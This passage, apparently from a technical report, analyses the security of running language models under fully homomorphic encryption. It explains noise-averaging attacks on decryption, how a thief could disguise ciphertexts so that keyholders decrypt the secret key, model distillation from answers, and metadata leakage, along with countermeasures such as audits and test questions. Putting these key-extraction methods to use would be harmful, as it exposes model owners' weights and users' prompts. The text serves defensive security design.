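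For CKKS, the usual remedy is to add random noise to each result before releasing it. If the keyholder adds a random number between −20 and 20 to 201, the recipient can no longer tell the exact value. This makes the result less precise, since the answer may now be anything from 1.81 to 2.21.

Adding too little noise is unsafe, because an attacker can ask for the same decryption many times and average the results. After 1,000 requests, the average in this example is typically within 0.4 of the true value, so the attacker can round it to 201 and work out the key. The keyholder could try to prevent this by always adding the same noise to the same ciphertext. But the attacker can get different noise by changing (123, 586) to (123, 587), which raises the result by exactly 1, and then subtracting the 1.

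Noise F times as large as the error hides the error for about F² requests. If each token counts as one request, a service that decrypts 1,000 tokens a second handles about 2³⁸ requests in ten years. It would need noise at least 2¹⁹ times as large as the error, plus a safety margin. Each doubling of the noise removes one bit of precision.

Threshold decryption makes this worse. In the earlier example with two keyholders, the first computes 123·9 = 1107. Anyone who sees that number can divide it by 123 to learn the keyholder's share, so each keyholder has to add noise before sending its result. The recipient then doubles the first contribution, including its noise, and subtracts the second. If each keyholder adds noise of up to 20, the result can be off by 60, and an answer of 2.01 may come out as 1.41. With five keyholders at x = 1 to 5, the multipliers are 5, −10, 10, −5 and 1, so the total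 noise can be 31 times what one keyholder adds, which loses about five more bits.

If the recipient needs 12 bits of precision, the level that worked for Llama, the encrypted run would have to be accurate to 36 bits: 12 for the result, 19 for the noise and 5 for the multipliers. Cerium's bootstrapping gives about 20 bits. Running the whole model at higher precision would use up more of the modulus at each level and require more bootstraps.

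Decrypting only the chosen token's number, written in binary, takes less computation. Before decryption, the computer can move each digit closer to exactly 0 or 1 with the polynomial 3x² − 2x³, which turns 0.99 into 0.9997 and 0.01 into 0.0003. A few rounds at a larger scale shrink the error enough to leave room for a lot of noise, and only the last step of each token needs the extra precision.

It is still hard to know how much noise is enough. Bossuat and colleagues report further attacks on versions that had security proofs, followed by new countermeasures. They call this an active area of research and do not cover it in their guidelines. A Lund University project that runs until January 2027 is testing another attack of this type, according to NSC's *Security of Fully Homomorphic Encryption for privacy-preserving machine learning* (2026).

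### Tricking the keyholders into decrypting the key

Noise does not help if the attacker chooses what the keyholders decrypt. FHE makes calculation possible by letting anyone change a ciphertext without the key, so no FHE scheme can be secure against an attacker who is free to submit altered ciphertexts for decryption.

The quickest way to exploit this is to submit a ciphertext that decrypts to the secret key. In the toy example, anyone can write down the ciphertext (100, 0), which decrypts to 100·5 + 0 = 500, or 5.00, the secret key. A keyholder might notice this request, but the attacker can disguise it by adding an ordinary ciphertext such as (47, 63), which stands for 3. The sum, (147, 63), decrypts to 7.98, and subtracting 3 leaves about 5. An attacker can do the same with the evaluation keys, because they contain the secret key in encrypted form.

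A theft through token numbers would therefore take far less than the 24 years estimated earlier, because the thief needs only the key. A key with 65,536 coefficients, each −1, 0 or 1, contains about 104,000 bits. The thief can use the encrypted computer to write those bits into false token numbers, 17 at a time, and needs

104,000 / 17 ≈ 6,100 decryptions.

That takes about six seconds at 1,000 a second, or an hour at Bel-0's speed. With the key, the thief can decrypt all the weights on its disk. If the beneficiary masks its answers, the keyholders cannot tell that anything is wrong. So anyone who gives a beneficiary encrypted weights and offers to decrypt its answers needs a way to check that each ciphertext came from an honest run of the model.

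### Proving that the machine ran the right model

The user of a hosted service has a similar problem, because a dishonest host could run a smaller, cheaper model and still return a valid ciphertext. Belfort points out that ordinary cloud AI services don't prove which model they ran either.

The ideal remedy is a short mathematical proof that the machine followed the program. For some steps, checking is much less work than computing. Take the matrix product

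(1, 2; 3, 4) × (5, 6; 7, 8) = (19, 22; 43, 50),

where semicolons separate the rows. To check it, multiply both sides by a random list, such as (1, 10). The right-hand side gives (239, 543). On the left, the second matrix gives (65, 87), and the first matrix turns this into (239, 543) as well. A wrong entry would almost certainly produce a mismatch. For two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, this check takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion for the product.

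A proof for a whole encrypted run is much harder, because it also has to cover the transforms, the rounding and the key switches. Transforming one polynomial with 48 primes takes 25 million butterflies. A Llama-3-8B prompt in Cerium needs 5,890 bootstraps. Even one such transform per bootstrap would give the proof almost 150 billion butterflies to cover, and each bootstrap contains many. If the weights are secret, the proof must also show that the machine used the right ones without revealing them.

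Repeating some of the work is more practical. Encrypted arithmetic uses whole numbers, so an honest second run of the same program gives exactly the same ciphertext. Auditors could rerun a random one in every hundred requests before the keyholders decrypt the results, which would add only 1% to the computation. They would need a copy of the encrypted weights, but they could not read the weights or the prompts. A thief who needs 6,100 false requests to get the key would on average make only about a hundred before an audit exposed the theft, enough for less than 2% of the key.

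The beneficiary would also have to prove that any mask it adds is an ordinary random number, because the mask could otherwise be a disguised copy of the key. That proof covers only one ciphertext instead of a whole model. The prompt needs a similar proof.

The user of a hosted service can send test questions whose correct answers the developer has supplied. Encryption helps because it prevents the host from telling a test from a real question. If the host used a model that needed less computation for one request in ten, and that model's answers always differed from the correct ones, the host would pass all 50 of 50 tests about once in 200 attempts.

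### Copying a model from its answers

Encryption does not stop distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. If the answers include scores for the whole vocabulary, they also leak some of the weights directly. In Llama-3-8B, the last matrix turns 4,096 numbers into 128,256 scores, so every possible list of scores lies in a 4,096-dimensional space. A rival can identify that space from about 4,096 sufficiently different lists, which reveals the model's width and the last matrix, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns. Returning only the chosen token prevents this leak, but the rival can still train on the text.

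The usual way to prevent imitation is to limit the number of queries. Keyholders who help to decrypt every token can count the tokens exactly, even if they cannot read them. But they cannot look for suspicious patterns in the questions, as an ordinary provider can, so the limit has to apply to everyone. This conflicts with the promise of access. A country whose officials generate 1,000 tokens a second receives more than 30 billion a year, so a limit low enough to prevent imitation might also prevent normal use.

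For now, the slowness of FHE is a stricter limit than any rule on how many answers a rival can collect. A system running at 1.7 tokens a second produces about 54 million tokens a year, and one running at one token a minute produces only about half a million. If the developer also sells an ordinary, unencrypted version of the same model, a rival would find it much easier to collect answers from that.

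### What the encryption does not cover

The server may learn which model the user has chosen, as well as the timing, size and network address of each request. Jayashankar and colleagues do not try to hide the choice of model. If a health ministry suddenly sends thousands of requests at night to a model that specialises in infectious diseases, an observer could suspect an outbreak without reading them.

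Users can hide some of this by making all requests look alike, but that takes more computation. With Bel-0, a 20-token answer takes about 12 seconds after the first token arrives. If the server always generated the 385 tokens that fit after a full-length prompt, every answer would take almost four minutes. To hide when they send real requests, users would also have to send dummy requests around the clock, and the server would have to process them all. A relay can hide the network address with little overhead.

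The software on the user's own device is a more serious risk. It handles the prompt before encryption and holds the secret key, so a faulty or malicious update could expose everything, however strong the encryption is. Users can reduce the risk by having independent experts inspect the source code and by building the program from it themselves. The keyholders' machines need the same care. Bossuat and colleagues note that researchers have already attacked some FHE software through side channels, using information that leaks from the way a computer carries out a calculation.

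| Who | What others must trust them to do | What reduces the need for trust |
|---|---|---|
| Designers of the scheme | Choose parameters that will withstand future attacks | Published guidelines, dense keys and a safety margin |
| Host | Run the promised model and keep the service available | Secret test questions |
| Beneficiary with encrypted weights | Submit only genuine answers for decryption | Random reruns and proofs for masks and prompts |
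| Keyholders | Add enough noise, keep their shares apart and answer requests | A suitable threshold and independent keyholders |
| Maker of the user's software | Keep the prompts and the key on the device | Open source code and independent inspection |
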